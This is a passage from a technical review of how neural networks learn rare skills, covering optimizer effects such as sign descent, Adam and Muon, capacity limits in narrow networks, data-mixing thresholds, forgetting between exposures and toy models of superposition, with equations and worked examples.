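Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Physics of Skill Learning*, found a much larger departure from the inverse law. They trained a two-layer network with Adam on two independent parity tasks, with frequencies of 1 and 0.1. The rarer task took about twice as long to learn, whereas the inverse law predicts ten times as long. Rapid progress on the rarer task began only when the network had finished learning the common one, which they call the Domino effect.

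Their Geometry model explains how this can happen. It treats the network's parameters as a point $\theta$, which starts at $\theta_0$. Each task $i$ has a direction $t_i$ in parameter space, and the skill $s_i$ is the distance the network has moved in that direction:

$$s_i=(\theta-\theta_0)\cdot t_i,\qquad L=\sum_i p_i\,(1-s_i)^2 .$$

A skill is absent at 0 and complete at 1. If the directions have length 1, each task contributes a gradient of size $2p_i(1-s_i)$.

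Suppose that there are four parameters and two tasks, with frequencies of 0.9 and 0.1, and that the directions are

$$t_1=\tfrac12(1,1,1,1),\qquad t_2=\tfrac12(1,-1,1,-1).$$

These directions are orthogonal, so moving along one doesn't change the position along the other. Plain gradient descent moves along both at once, at speeds proportional to the task frequencies, so the rare task takes nine times as long to learn as the common one.

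Sign descent, a simplified version of Adam, moves every parameter by the same fixed amount and uses the gradient only to choose between up and down. At the start, the common task's gradient is nine times as large, so all four parameters go up. Two of these moves help the rare task and two hurt it equally, so it makes no progress. When less than a ninth of the common task remains, the rare task's gradient is larger, and the second and fourth parameters reverse direction. The rare task then advances as fast as the common one did, because the size of the gradient doesn't affect the step. Learning both tasks takes about twice as long as learning one, even if the rare task is a thousand times rarer.

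Simulations with 1,000 parameters and random orthogonal directions gave the same pattern. With plain gradient descent, the learning time of the rarer task grew roughly as $1/p$. With sign descent, it levelled off at twice that of the common task. Adam's learning time fell between the two. One likely reason is that Adam's running estimate of gradient size stays high for a while after the network learns the common task, which keeps the steps small. Liu and colleagues suggest this explanation for a different experiment, in which sign descent also learned faster than Adam.

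A rare task is delayed like this only if it shares parameters with the common one. Liu and colleagues tested sign descent on a loss with four terms weighted 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. All four terms fell at the same pace when each had its own parameter, but they fell one after another when each depended on a mixture of the parameters. The behavior of plain gradient descent did not differ between the two cases.

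They then trained networks to square two numbers, the second of which was zero in 99% of examples. Over 100 random starts, ordinary networks learned the two squares one after the other, while networks with a separate part for each number learned them in parallel. However, in the Geometry model, separate parts raised the loss early in training because common skills could no longer use all the parameters. Separate parts are also hard to design for a task such as language, where nobody knows in advance how to divide the work into skills.

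### How long a very rare skill waits

If sign descent made every rare skill wait only for the skills ahead of it, extreme rarity would hardly matter. The Resource model, a simplification of the Geometry model, shows where this stops being true. It treats the network's capacity to change as a resource that tasks divide in proportion to their gradients. Let $u_i=1-s_i$ be the part of skill $i$ that the network has yet to learn. Then

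$$\frac{du_i}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{p_i u_i}{\sum_j p_j u_j+N_0},$$

where $\eta$ is an effective learning rate and $N_0$ represents movement of the parameters that benefits no task. Liu and colleagues solve this equation, and their solution gives the time needed to bring $u_i$ down to a chosen level:

$$t=\frac1\eta\left[\sum_j(1-u_j)+\frac{N_0}{p_i}\ln\frac1{u_i}\right].$$

The sum adds up how much of each skill the network has learned by then, so it can't exceed the number of skills. If $N_0=0$, the sum is the only term. Suppose there are two tasks in that case, and a skill counts as learned when 1% of it is left to learn. The rarer task then takes 1.5 times as long as the common one if it is ten times rarer, and 1.9 times as long if it is a hundred times rarer. The ratio approaches 2 but never goes much beyond it.

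The term with $N_0$ brings back the inverse law for rare skills. If $N_0$ is 0.001, the term adds 0.05 units of time for a skill with a frequency of 0.1 and about 4,600 units for a skill with a frequency of one in a million. One unit is $1/\eta$, the time one skill takes alone without waste. The constant delay therefore applies to skills whose frequency is well above $N_0$, while much rarer skills again take a time proportional to $1/p$. In the simulations, noisier gradients and smaller batches raised $N_0$, and so did higher learning rates over most of the range. Liu and colleagues chose $N_0$ to fit each simulation, so its value for a large network is unknown.

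The frequency cutoff also depends on whether the network learns skills in turn or in parallel. In the quanta model, where it learns them in parallel, the cutoff falls as $1/S$ after $S$ steps and the excess loss falls as $S^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$. If the network instead learns skills strictly in turn and each takes the same time, the number of skills learned grows in proportion to $S$, so the cutoff falls as $S^{-(\alpha+1)}$ and the excess loss as $S^{-\alpha}$. Liu and colleagues tested these predictions on multitask sparse parity with 500 subtasks and several settings of Adam. For the best-performing settings, the measured exponents tended to lie between the two predictions.

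### Skills that build on other skills

In the tasks described so far, learning one subtask did not make another easier. Liu and colleagues also tried three related parity tasks that were equally frequent. The first used bits 1 and 2, the second used bits 3 and 4, and the third used all four, so its answer was the parity of the first two answers. The network began to learn the third task right after it finished the other two. To check that the delay wasn't just due to the larger number of bits, they replaced the third task with one on four unrelated bits, which the network learned much later. All the tasks had the same frequency, so the difference came from what the network could reuse from the first two tasks.

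Minniti and colleagues turn their estimate of learning time into a rule for what a network learns next. They call a skill's frequency, $p_q$, its demand, and its difficulty given what the network can already do, $\kappa_q$, its conditional complexity. A skill's priority is

$$\omega_q=\frac{p_q}{\kappa_q},$$

and the network should next learn the skill with the highest priority among those within reach.

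They first tested frequency alone, with 64 parity tasks of two relevant bits each. Frequency fell in inverse proportion to rank, from about 21% of inputs for the most common task to 0.3% for the rarest. The rank correlation between frequency and learning time was $-0.80$, where $-1$ would mean that the network learned the tasks in exact order from most to least common. Two more runs from different starting values gave $-0.77$ and $-0.71$.

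They then reassigned the frequencies among the tasks in two further runs. The correlation weakened to $-0.71$ and $-0.63$, but it would have disappeared if the early tasks had been learned first only because they were easier. Frequency therefore affected the order directly. It didn't fully determine the order, even though every task had the same number of relevant bits.

To study reuse, Minniti and colleagues arranged parity tasks in trees, a setup they call hierarchical sparse parity. A task at the top of a tree is an ordinary parity. A child task combines its parent's answer with a new parity using NAND, a logical operation that gives 0 if both inputs are 1 and 1 otherwise. The network receives the bits and a label for the task, but no information about the tree. It can learn the parent first and build on it, or learn the child's whole function directly.

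They varied how often the child tasks appeared relative to their parents and pooled three runs, with 96 parent-child pairs in total:

| Child's frequency relative to its parent's | Pairs in which the network learned the child first |
|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 0 of 96 |
| 2 times | 7 of 96 |
| 5 times | 73 of 96 |

By the priority rule, the network learns a child task before its parent if the child's advantage in frequency exceeds its disadvantage in difficulty. For most pairs, then, the child was between two and five times as hard to learn as the parent. The change in frequencies may also have altered how the network solved the child tasks. At a frequency ratio of 5, the loss curves were better described by assuming that the network learned each task directly than by assuming that children relied on their parents. This is consistent with the network using a shortcut on the child tasks, although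 loss curves alone can't show how it solved them.

Difficulty can outweigh a large difference in demand. In another experiment, each of 32 tasks combined a private part, which depended on a single bit, with a three-bit parity that eight tasks shared. Inputs from all eight tasks needed the shared parity, while only inputs from a single task needed that task's private part. Yet in the task that Minniti and colleagues followed closely, the network learned the private part by step 750 and the shared parity only around step 12,000. Between these steps, the loss stayed close to half a bit, the lowest possible value for a network that has learned only one of the two parts. In the same run, the network solved all 32 tasks perfectly at its best checkpoint but only 28 at the end.

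In a larger hierarchy of 60 tasks, frequency usually seemed to matter more than depth. Learning time was proportional to $p^{-0.98}$, almost exactly the inverse law, and rose by only about 14% with each extra level in the tree.

### Optimizers and heavy-tailed data

The parity experiments have tens or hundreds of skills, while language has a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, most of them rare. Several groups have studied how this long tail interacts with the optimizer. Kunstner and colleagues looked for the cause of the gap in their GPT-2 experiment, where Adam made progress on rare words while stochastic gradient descent stalled. The gap remained when they computed the gradient from the full data set at every step, so it doesn't come from rare words being absent from many batches. It also appeared in a linear model that had to fit random inputs. The rescaling that makes Adam resemble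 sign descent mattered most. Momentum, which averages gradients over several steps, had less effect on the gap between common and rare words.

Kunstner and colleagues also prove a simple case in which each class has a single input and all the inputs are orthogonal. In continuous time, the loss on class $k$ falls as $1/(p_k t)$ under gradient descent, so a class a thousand times rarer takes a thousand times as long to reach the same loss. Under sign descent, the loss falls exponentially at a rate that doesn't depend on frequency. They acknowledge that this setting favours sign descent, because each input lines up with its own parameters. Liu and colleagues found that the Domino effect disappears in this arrangement.

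In *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models*, Frederik Kunstner and Francis Bach work out how vocabulary size affects the training of a model that predicts the next word from the current one. With the largest step size they consider, gradient descent multiplies the error on the $k$-th most common word by $1-1/k$ at every step, so after $t$ steps it has learned roughly the $t$ most common words. Under Zipf's law, the words ranked 10 to 100 make up about as much of the text as those ranked 100 to 1,000, so each tenfold increase in training steps removes the same share of the initial error. With 32,000 words, that share is about 22%.

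Sign descent needs far fewer steps. For the same vocabulary, the paper's formulas put the time to remove 90% of the error at about 5,700 steps for gradient descent and 210 for sign descent. This advantage depends on the heavy tail. If frequencies fall faster than $1/k$, gradient descent no longer needs more steps as the vocabulary grows. Sign descent still does, because its fixed-size steps keep overshooting and must be smaller when there are more words.

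The Muon optimizer narrows the gap between how well networks learn common and rare items. Wang and colleagues trained a transformer with 160 million parameters to answer questions about more than 200,000 invented people, whose frequencies followed a power law. Muon, Adam and stochastic gradient descent all reached nearly perfect accuracy on the common people. On the rare ones, stochastic gradient descent performed poorly, Adam did better, and Muon learned faster and more evenly than either.

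In Wang and colleagues' explanation, parts of a transformer act as an associative memory, a matrix that turns a cue (such as a person's name and "birthday") into an answer. Each fact contributes its own component to the gradient, whose size reflects the fact's frequency. Muon equalizes these components, so the model learns rare facts as fast as common ones. When Wang and colleagues used Muon only for the matrices that they regard as memories, and Adam for the rest, they got most of Muon's benefit for people who appear rarely in the training data. Using Muon only for the matrices that determine which earlier words the model attends to helped little.

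They prove the effect for a one-layer memory with orthogonal facts. If a fifth of the facts receive 80% of the inputs, a single step of gradient descent large enough to make one fact nearly certain can leave the least-learned fact with a probability barely better than a random guess. With Muon, all the facts reach nearly the same probability. With sign descent, their stand-in for Adam, learning is balanced if the network encodes different facts in separate coordinates, but it can be very uneven if the coordinates overlap.

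*Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a related model. In that model, sign descent could match Muon only if it were given the right coordinates for the task in advance, which isn't possible in practice. In *Sharp Capacity Scaling of Spectral Optimizers in Learning Associative Memory* (2026), Muon and AdamW (a common version of Adam) performed about equally when all items had the same frequency, but AdamW deteriorated much more sharply than Muon as the frequencies became more unequal. These runs lasted only 512 steps, so they measure how fast each optimizer learns rare items but don't show whether AdamW would eventually catch up.

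An optimizer can reach a lower average loss without learning rare skills better. Liu and colleagues simulated AdEMAMix, an optimizer that adds a long-term average of past gradients to Adam, on 40 tasks that had to share ten parameters. AdEMAMix reached a lower loss than Adam by improving the skills that Adam had learned well, while the skills that Adam had learned poorly got worse.

### From parities to text

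Researchers can show that frequency causes the order of learning by setting the frequencies by hand, as they did with the reassigned parity tasks. But they also made most of these tasks independent and about equally hard, so frequency was the main thing that could order them. A correlation of $-0.80$ under those conditions does not estimate the correlation in language, where difficulty varies widely and skills share many parts. The hierarchical tasks relax both restrictions, but their designers still chose how the parts fit together. Minniti and colleagues note that their theory remains untested on natural language, and that complex skills may develop gradually rather than all at once.

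The rare tasks were also not very rare. The rarest made up a tenth of the inputs in Liu and colleagues' two-task experiment, one in 300 in Minniti and colleagues' 64-task experiment, and one in 17,000 in Michaud and colleagues' experiment. Applying the results to a one-in-a-million disturbance means extrapolating the relation between frequency and learning time to a frequency about 60 times lower than the lowest of these. Over that range, learning time grows about 28-fold if it follows $p^{-0.81}$ and about 60-fold if it follows the inverse law. Control bits also identify the subtask exactly, whereas a real disturbance may look much like a common situation.

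If rare skills come late because they contribute little to the average loss, giving them more weight should speed up learning. Liu and colleagues tried this on real text. Kunstner and colleagues had found that extra weight on rare word classes could help stochastic gradient descent. But nobody knows the frequencies of the skills behind ordinary text, so Liu and colleagues used the loss as a stand-in, reasoning that a network does worst on what it has yet to learn. They trained a small GPT-2 model for 10,000 steps and at first weighted each token by its own loss.

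Doing this for the first 2,000 steps gave the largest improvement over ordinary training. Continuing for longer reduced the benefit and could even make the final model worse. The suspected cause is tokens that no model can predict. In a parity task, every rare input follows a rule that the network can learn. In text, the loss can also stay high because there is no rule to learn. Frequency doesn't separate the two cases, because random strings are rare too.

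## Controlled tests of model size: why small networks miss rare tasks

The synthetic experiments mostly measured when a network learns a rare task. To test whether a small network would ever learn it, researchers have to vary the network's size and allow ample data and training time. Scaling laws suggest that part of the gap between small and large networks is permanent. If the scaling exponents from the reanalysis of the Chinchilla experiments hold for any amount of data, a network about seven times larger, with the best split of computation between parameters and data, reaches a lower loss than the small network could reach with unlimited data. Huang and colleagues start from a similar argument and ask what the small network is missing.

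### Which features a narrow network keeps

They first study a mixture of regression tasks that they can solve exactly. Each input consists of a task label and a vector $x$ of independent random numbers with variance 1. Task $k$ has frequency $p_k$, and its answer consists of several numbers. The $j$-th number depends only on the component of $x$ along a direction $b_{k,j}$, and has variance $\lambda_{k,j}$. These directions are the features, and they are all at right angles to each other. The network compresses $x$ to $N$ numbers, where $N$ is its width, and then computes the answer with a separate linear readout for each task, so the tasks share only those $N$ dimensions.

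The proof that the best network keeps the $N$ features with the largest utility takes four steps:

1. The $N$ numbers describe $x$ only within an $N$-dimensional subspace. Let $q_{k,j}$ be the squared length of the part of $b_{k,j}$ that lies inside it. This is 1 if the subspace contains the feature and 0 if the feature is perpendicular to it.
2. The best readout explains a fraction $q_{k,j}$ of the feature's variance and leaves an error of $\lambda_{k,j}(1-q_{k,j})$. The expected loss is therefore
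$$L=\sum_{k,j}p_k\lambda_{k,j}\,(1-q_{k,j}).$$
3. Because the features are orthogonal, the values of $q_{k,j}$ add up to at most $N$.
4. The network thus has a budget of $N$ to divide among the features, with at most 1 for each. Moving some of the budget from a feature with a low utility $p_k\lambda_{k,j}$ to one with a higher utility always lowers the loss. The minimum gives 1 to each of the $N$ features with the highest utilities and nothing to the rest.

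Suppose the input has three dimensions. A common task makes up 90% of examples and has two features, with variances of 1 and 0.25. A rare task makes up the other 10% and has one feature, with a variance of 1. The common task's features have utilities of 0.9 and 0.225, and the rare task's feature has a utility of 0.1.

| Width | Features kept | Loss on the common task | Loss on the rare task | Expected loss |
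|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Common task's first | 0.25 | 1 | 0.325 |
| 2 (best choice) | Both of the common task's | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 2 (alternative) | First of each task | 0.25 | 0 | 0.225 |
| 3 | All three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A network of width 2 has room for the main feature of each task, but it gets a lower expected loss by learning the common task perfectly and ignoring the rare one. This remains the best choice unless the rare task makes up more than 20% of the examples. Yet even a network of width 1 could solve the rare task completely if it trained only on that task.

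With many tasks, this effect can push the rarest ones far down the ranking. If the frequencies of 32 tasks fall as the inverse square of rank, as in most of Huang and colleagues' experiments, and the variances within each task fall in the same way, the rarest task's first feature ranks behind 113 others, 31 of which belong to the most common task. The best network of width 32 then covers only the 11 or 12 most common tasks, although it has enough dimensions to give each task one. As in Brill's model, a common task uses more capacity as the network grows.

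Huang and colleagues trained networks of many widths for 100,000 steps, and the loss on each task closely matched the theorem's prediction. When they extended training to a million steps for six of the widths, the tasks that hadn't fit in the network still didn't improve. The small networks failed on the rare tasks because of the other tasks in the mixture. Even a network of width 5 could have learned most of any single task, since five features accounted for 90% of a task's variance.

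When the tasks also differed in complexity, frequency alone no longer determined the order. The rarest task was also the most complex, and its third feature had enough variance to come before some minor features of more common tasks.

### How a narrow network loses what it has learned

The theorem describes the best network, but a rare example still changes the parameters of a network that has no room for the task. Suppose that the width-2 network has learned both common features when a rare example arrives. The update turns one of its directions, say the one for the common task's second feature, by a small angle $\theta$ towards the rare feature. The network now captures a share $\cos^2\theta$ of the common feature and $\sin^2\theta$ of the rare one. If $\mu_N$ is the utility of the weakest common feature that the network holds, and $p_r\lambda_r$ is the utility of the rare feature, the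 expected loss changes by

$$\Delta L=(\mu_N-p_r\lambda_r)\sin^2\theta .$$

In the example this is $0.125\sin^2\theta$, so the turn raises the expected loss, and further training reverses the turn. In general, the common solution is stable if $p_r\lambda_r<\mu_N$. A wider network also holds weaker common features, so $\mu_N$ falls as the width grows. The network begins to retain the rare feature at about the width where $\mu_N$ falls to $p_r\lambda_r$.

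In the simplest case, a network of width 1 trains on two tasks, each with one feature of variance 1. After a rare example turns the network by a small angle, steps on the common task reverse the turn. $G$ of these steps multiply the angle by about $e^{-2\eta G}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. If $\eta$ is 0.001, 82% of the angle remains after 100 steps and 14% after 1,000.

A wide network avoids most of this forgetting because the common tasks almost stop changing it once it has learned them. Huang and colleagues prove that the combined gradient of the common tasks is at most $2\sqrt{\mu_1\delta}$, where $\mu_1$ is the largest common utility and $\delta$ is the part of the expected loss that comes from the common tasks. When the network has learned those tasks well, $\delta$ is small, so training on them barely disturbs the spare dimensions. The network therefore retains what it learned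 from one rare example until the next one arrives.

To test this, they changed the spacing of the rare examples but kept their total number the same. They withheld the rarest task, which made up about 6 in 10,000 examples, for up to 1,280 steps and then put all the missing examples into one batch. After the longest gap, nearly 400 of the 512 examples in the batch came from that task. Narrow networks learned some of the task from each such batch but lost it before the next, while wide networks kept more of it and built on it. Longer gaps reduced final performance at every width, but much more steeply in narrow networks.

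The expected loss was the same for every spacing, so the utility theorem can't explain the difference. Forgetting between batches probably explains much of it, since the measured signal fell during the gaps. The optimizer may also explain some of it. Huang and colleagues used a version of Adam and capped the size of the gradient, so a batch with 400 rare examples moved the network much less than 400 times as far as a batch with one.

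### New tasks in ordinary pretraining text

Huang and colleagues then looked for the same effects in language models. They trained five models from the openly documented OLMo family, with roughly 4 million to 4 billion parameters, on up to 210 billion tokens. They inserted two artificial tasks into the training text, which was very unlikely to contain them already.

Both tasks use 100 random tokens, each with a secret number from 0 to 99, and every example starts with two of these tokens. In the comparison task, the third token shows whether the first number is smaller than the second. In modular addition, the third token is the one whose number equals the sum of the first two, less 100 if the sum is 100 or more. Each task has 10,000 examples. The models trained on half and were tested on the other half to see whether they had learned the rule or only memorized examples.

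The task frequencies ranged from 7.8 in 1,000 to 2.4 in 100 million. At the lowest frequency, one example appeared in every ten batches of about 4.2 million tokens each, or about 5,000 examples in a full run. Larger models learned rarer versions of the tasks than small models did, and they got both training and test examples right. Within a run, the models learned more frequent tasks first. On modular addition, only the larger models at the higher frequencies showed grokking, a late and sudden rise in test accuracy.

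A larger model might simply learn faster from the same text. To check this, Huang and colleagues compared models at points where they predicted ordinary text equally well. When the comparison task had a frequency between 2.4 in a million and 2.4 in 100,000, models of every size had about the same loss on it at those points, though larger models reached them sooner. At 2.4 in 10 million, or one example per batch, the smaller models stopped improving on the task one after another, each at a different loss, while larger models kept improving.

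The spacing of the examples mattered here too. Huang and colleagues inserted one example in every batch, or 10 in every tenth batch, and so on up to 100 in every hundredth batch. Short gaps made almost no difference, but longer ones raised the loss on the task.

They also looked for the features the models used. In a model that had learned the comparison task, a single direction in the first layer encoded the order of the 100 tokens. When they copied the value along this direction from one example to another, the model's answer changed as expected in 96% of cases. For modular addition, the features were periodic waves over the 100 numbers. Models contained more of these features when they were larger or had been trained on the task more often, and models with more of them tended to do better on the tests.

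Finally, they measured the overlap between the gradients from ordinary text and the comparison task in the neurons most involved in that task. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. The similarity was about 0.10 in the 20-million-parameter model, with a standard deviation of 0.09, and close to zero in the 1-billion-parameter model. Ordinary text therefore pushed the small model's task neurons erratically and barely affected those of the large model. Two unrelated vectors are usually closer to a right angle when they have more dimensions, so the larger model's size may be enough to explain the difference. The measure also doesn't show how much of the task each step erased, since it only captures overlap at single steps.

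Huang and colleagues note that they didn't test larger models, models trained for much longer, or extreme frequencies. The language model runs lasted about 50,000 steps, so the evidence that small networks never catch up comes from the regression tasks. In the language model experiments, they varied only task frequency, because they had no good measure of a natural task's complexity.

### Critical mixing ratios

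In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025), Gu, Lyu and colleagues found a much sharper limit for facts. They generated biographies of invented people, each with five details such as a birth date and an employer, and mixed them into web text. The mixing ratio is the biographies' share of the training tokens.

With 320,000 biographies, a model with 70 million parameters recalled 0.8% of the details at a mixing ratio of 25%, barely better than guessing. It recalled 7% at a ratio of 30%, 40% at a ratio of 40% and 58% at a ratio of 45%. Larger models showed the same jump. When Gu and colleagues held the ratio fixed and varied model size, accuracy stayed near zero up to a critical size and then rose quickly to more than 60%.

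Longer training didn't remove the threshold. At a ratio of 20%, the 70-million-parameter model trained on each biography about 3,000 times over 512 billion tokens and still recalled almost nothing. At high ratios, halving the ratio roughly doubled the number of steps needed to reach a given accuracy. Below about 40%, that number grew exponentially or faster as the ratio fell.

Gu and colleagues explain the jump by comparing what capacity is worth in each part of the data. Suppose that the loss on web text falls as $AM^{-\alpha}$ with the model's capacity $M$. One more unit of capacity spent on web text saves $\alpha AM^{-(\alpha+1)}$. If the model spends that unit on a fact with frequency $f$, it saves an amount proportional to $f$. The best model therefore stores the fact only if $f$ is above a threshold

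$$f_{\text{thres}}\propto M^{-(\alpha+1)},$$

which is the same power law as the parameter cutoff in the quanta model. All the biographies have the same frequency, so they all become worth learning at about the same point.

A test of the power law used 10,000 biographies whose frequencies varied widely. The threshold fell as model size to the power $-1.15$, while the exponent predicted from the loss on web text was $-1.28$. Doubling the number of parameters thus lowered the threshold by a factor of about 2.2, close to the predicted 2.4.

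Gu and colleagues found that a model with 410 million parameters learned almost nothing from 1.28 million biographies at a mixing ratio of 20%. When they deleted half of the biographies and repeated the rest twice as often, the same model recalled 37% of the details in those that remained, but it recalled only 1.2% when they kept 62.5% of the biographies. So the model could store hundreds of thousands of facts, but it learned them only when each appeared often enough.

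The jump that appeared with facts also appeared when models had to calculate the slope between two points or find the largest of 30 numbers. On the second task, a 70-million-parameter model answered 60% of new questions correctly after seeing fewer than 3,500 different examples, far too few for it to have memorized the possible inputs.

Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, found a frequency threshold for a more natural task, saying which of two countries is larger. Models with 163 million parameters learned the task when examples of it made up 0.1% of the training data, but not when they made up 0.01%. Below the threshold, the models relied on simpler cues. They tended to pick the country that appeared more often in the text early in training, and later favoured the one in a particular position in the question.

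| Study | Model size | What was rare | Frequency at which learning failed | Frequency at which it succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | 70 million | One of 320,000 biographies | Once per 128 million tokens | Once per 71 million tokens (58% recalled) |
| Gu and colleagues | 410 million | One of 1.28 million biographies | Once per 427 million tokens | Once per 320 million tokens (80% recalled) |
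| Chan and colleagues | 163 million | All examples of country comparison | 0.01% of the data | 0.1% of the data |
| Huang and colleagues | 4 million to 4 billion | All examples of token comparison | One per 4.2 million tokens (smaller models stalled) | One per 420,000 tokens (all sizes improved alike) |

The biography frequencies assume about 100 tokens per biography, which matches the number of repetitions that Gu and colleagues give. They can't be compared directly with the frequencies for the comparison task, because a model has to store each biography separately and seeing one doesn't help with another. It can therefore fail on a set of biographies that makes up a quarter of its training data. When a task follows a rule, every example helps with all the others, so the relevant frequency is that of the whole task.

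### Forgetting between exposures

If a network forgets each rare example before the next one arrives, no number of repetitions will be enough for it to learn. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) measured this forgetting in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* They resumed the pretraining of OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters and inserted passages about invented people and places, in some runs ten times at intervals of 100 steps. After each exposure, the probability of the correct words jumped and then declined. The larger model gained more from each exposure, but models that had already trained on more text did not gain more than less trained ones.

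The remaining share of the gain fell linearly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so each tenfold increase in steps removed about the same amount. Chang and colleagues extend this line to zero to infer a "learnability threshold", an interval between exposures beyond which a model would never learn a fact. They didn't observe the threshold directly. Logarithmic forgetting is much slower in the long run than the exponential forgetting in Huang and colleagues' one-dimensional example, so some of the gain may last a long time.

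Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, found traces of documents that a model had seen only once. They repeated the last 50 billion tokens of training for a model with 1 billion parameters and inserted thousands of documents, most of them only once. They compared each inserted document with a similar one they had left out, and the model with a released one whose training was otherwise the same. Seeing a new document once raised its average log-probability by about 0.02 nats per token. Documents inserted during the first 4,000 of nearly 24,000 updates kept at most 21% of their peak effect.

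When Banaei and colleagues inserted documents up to 32 times, the effect grew almost in proportion to the number of exposures. The 32 copies were about 750 updates apart on average, and the model still built on the earlier exposures. This is evidence against a sharp learnability threshold at that interval, even for a fairly small model. However, the learning rate fell to zero during the run, which makes a model less likely to forget what it learns late. Assigning a higher probability to the exact text also doesn't mean the model could recall a fact from it.

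*Hubble* (2025) reports the same pattern for passages that appeared 256 times in training. Memorization of these passages peaked after the last copy and then faded, and it was weaker for passages that appeared early in training than for those that appeared late.

A network can forget old information even when it has room to keep it. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models on new data while keeping their predictions stable on text the models had generated themselves. This nearly eliminated forgetting in models with spare capacity, but in models close to capacity, new information still displaced the old.

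### Sample efficiency and expressivity

One rival explanation is that larger networks learn more from each example, in which case a small network would need more data but could eventually catch up. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, give strong evidence that larger networks do learn from fewer examples. They trained transformers on 100,000 random 100-bit sequences whose frequencies followed Zipf's law. Larger models memorized a given sequence after fewer presentations, even though the sequences had no structure to exploit.

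The models also became better at memorizing as training went on. In 12-layer models, the number of presentations needed to memorize a sequence fell as about the 0.7 power of its frequency rank, so a sequence 1,000 times rarer took only about eight times as long to memorize. This trend stopped at some rank, and in smaller models it stopped at more common sequences. The number of sequences a model could memorize grew in proportion to its parameter count, and models memorized them roughly in order of frequency. Larger networks therefore learned faster and could memorize more sequences.

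Sample efficiency alone can't explain why small regression networks made no progress between 100,000 and a million steps, or why 3,000 repetitions of a biography had almost no effect. It does fit the results on the more frequent versions of the comparison task, where small OLMo models lagged behind larger ones but followed the same path.

The other rival explanation is that small networks can't express the solution at all. Huang and colleagues rule this out by construction for their regression tasks, and the deleted biographies in Gu and colleagues' work are evidence against it for facts. The small OLMo models learned the comparison task when it was frequent, so they could express that solution too. The question remains open for modular addition, because the small models didn't master it at any frequency tested, while larger models did.

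It is also unclear whether small models fail to learn tasks in natural text because they lack capacity or because the tasks are too rare. Chan and colleagues followed the released OLMo-2 models through pretraining without adding any examples. The 1- and 7-billion-parameter models never learned to compare the areas of countries, while the 13-billion-parameter model learned after about 1 trillion tokens and the 32-billion-parameter model after about 400 billion. They attribute the failures to a lack of capacity. But their 163-million-parameter model learned the comparison from a small share of synthetic examples, which suggests that the 1- and 7-billion-parameter models failed because the task was too rare in natural text. However, the synthetic examples covered the same countries as the test, so the 163-million-parameter model could have memorized some of the answers.

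Outside controlled experiments, the effects of size and frequency look gradual. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked language models for scholarly references on 24 topics and checked whether the references were real. Across 16 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, accuracy rose smoothly with model size and with the number of published works on the topic, and these two factors explained 60% of the variation. Each fact could still have a sharp threshold, because accuracy on a topic averages over many facts of different frequencies.

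## Toy models of superposition: when rare features are dropped or share space

The narrow regression networks of Huang and colleagues drop the features of lowest utility because each dimension can hold only one feature. This limit comes partly from the networks' linear readout. A simple nonlinearity makes superposition possible, so a rare feature might share dimensions with others instead of disappearing. Researchers study this in toy models small enough to inspect completely.

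### Squeezing features through a bottleneck

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained a small network to copy its input through a narrow layer. The input $x$ is a list of $n$ numbers, each of which is the value of one feature. An inactive feature has the value 0, and an active one has a random value between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The network compresses the list to $m$ numbers, where $m$ is smaller than $n$, and then tries to rebuild it:

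$$h=Wx,\qquad x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h+b).$$

The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero, and $b$ is a list of adjustable offsets called biases. The column $W_i$ of the matrix $W$ is the direction that stores feature $i$. If its length is close to 1, the network represents the feature, and if its length is 0, the feature is absent. The loss is the squared error on each feature multiplied by an importance $I_i$ that the experimenter sets:

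$$L=\mathbb{E}\sum_i I_i\,(x_i-x_i')^2 .$$

To see what determines $W$, suppose that only one feature is active and has the value 1. Added up over the choice of active feature, the loss is

$$\underbrace{\sum_i I_i\bigl(1-\mathrm{ReLU}(\lVert W_i\rVert^2+b_i)\bigr)^2}_{\text{feature benefit}}+\underbrace{\sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_j\cdot W_i+b_j)^2}_{\text{interference}} .$$

The network lowers the feature-benefit term by representing more features. The interference term grows when directions overlap, because an active feature then changes the outputs for its neighbours. Without the ReLU, any overlap between two features adds to the loss, and the loss is lowest when the $m$ most important features each get their own dimension. With the ReLU, an overlap that would push an output below zero doesn't add to the loss, so two features in opposite directions don't interfere as long as only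 one is active.

In one demonstration, Elhage and colleagues had a network store five features of different importance in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always active, the network stored only the two most important, at right angles. When each feature was inactive 80% of the time, it stored four features as two opposite pairs and dropped the least important. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

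### Two features in one dimension

Training can leave a feature out, store it in a direction that overlaps with others, or give it a dimension of its own. Elhage and colleagues mapped where each outcome occurs by training networks with two features and a single dimension. They fixed the importance of feature 1 at 1, varied that of feature 2 from 0.1 to 10, and varied how often the features were active, using the same frequency for both. Their map, which they call a phase diagram, has sharp boundaries between the outcomes. A calculation that compares the arrangements $W=(1,0)$, $W=(0,1)$ and $W=(1,-1)$ gives similar boundaries.

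We can make the same comparison when the frequencies differ. Let feature 1 be active with probability $p_1$ and feature 2, independently, with probability $p_2$, and let both have importance 1.

If the network drops feature 2, it can copy feature 1 exactly, and the best it can do for feature 2 is to output its mean, $p_2/2$. The expected loss is then the variance of feature 2. The mean square of a random number between 0 and 1 is $1/3$, so

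$$L_{\text{drop}}=\frac{p_2}{3}-\frac{p_2^2}{4}.$$

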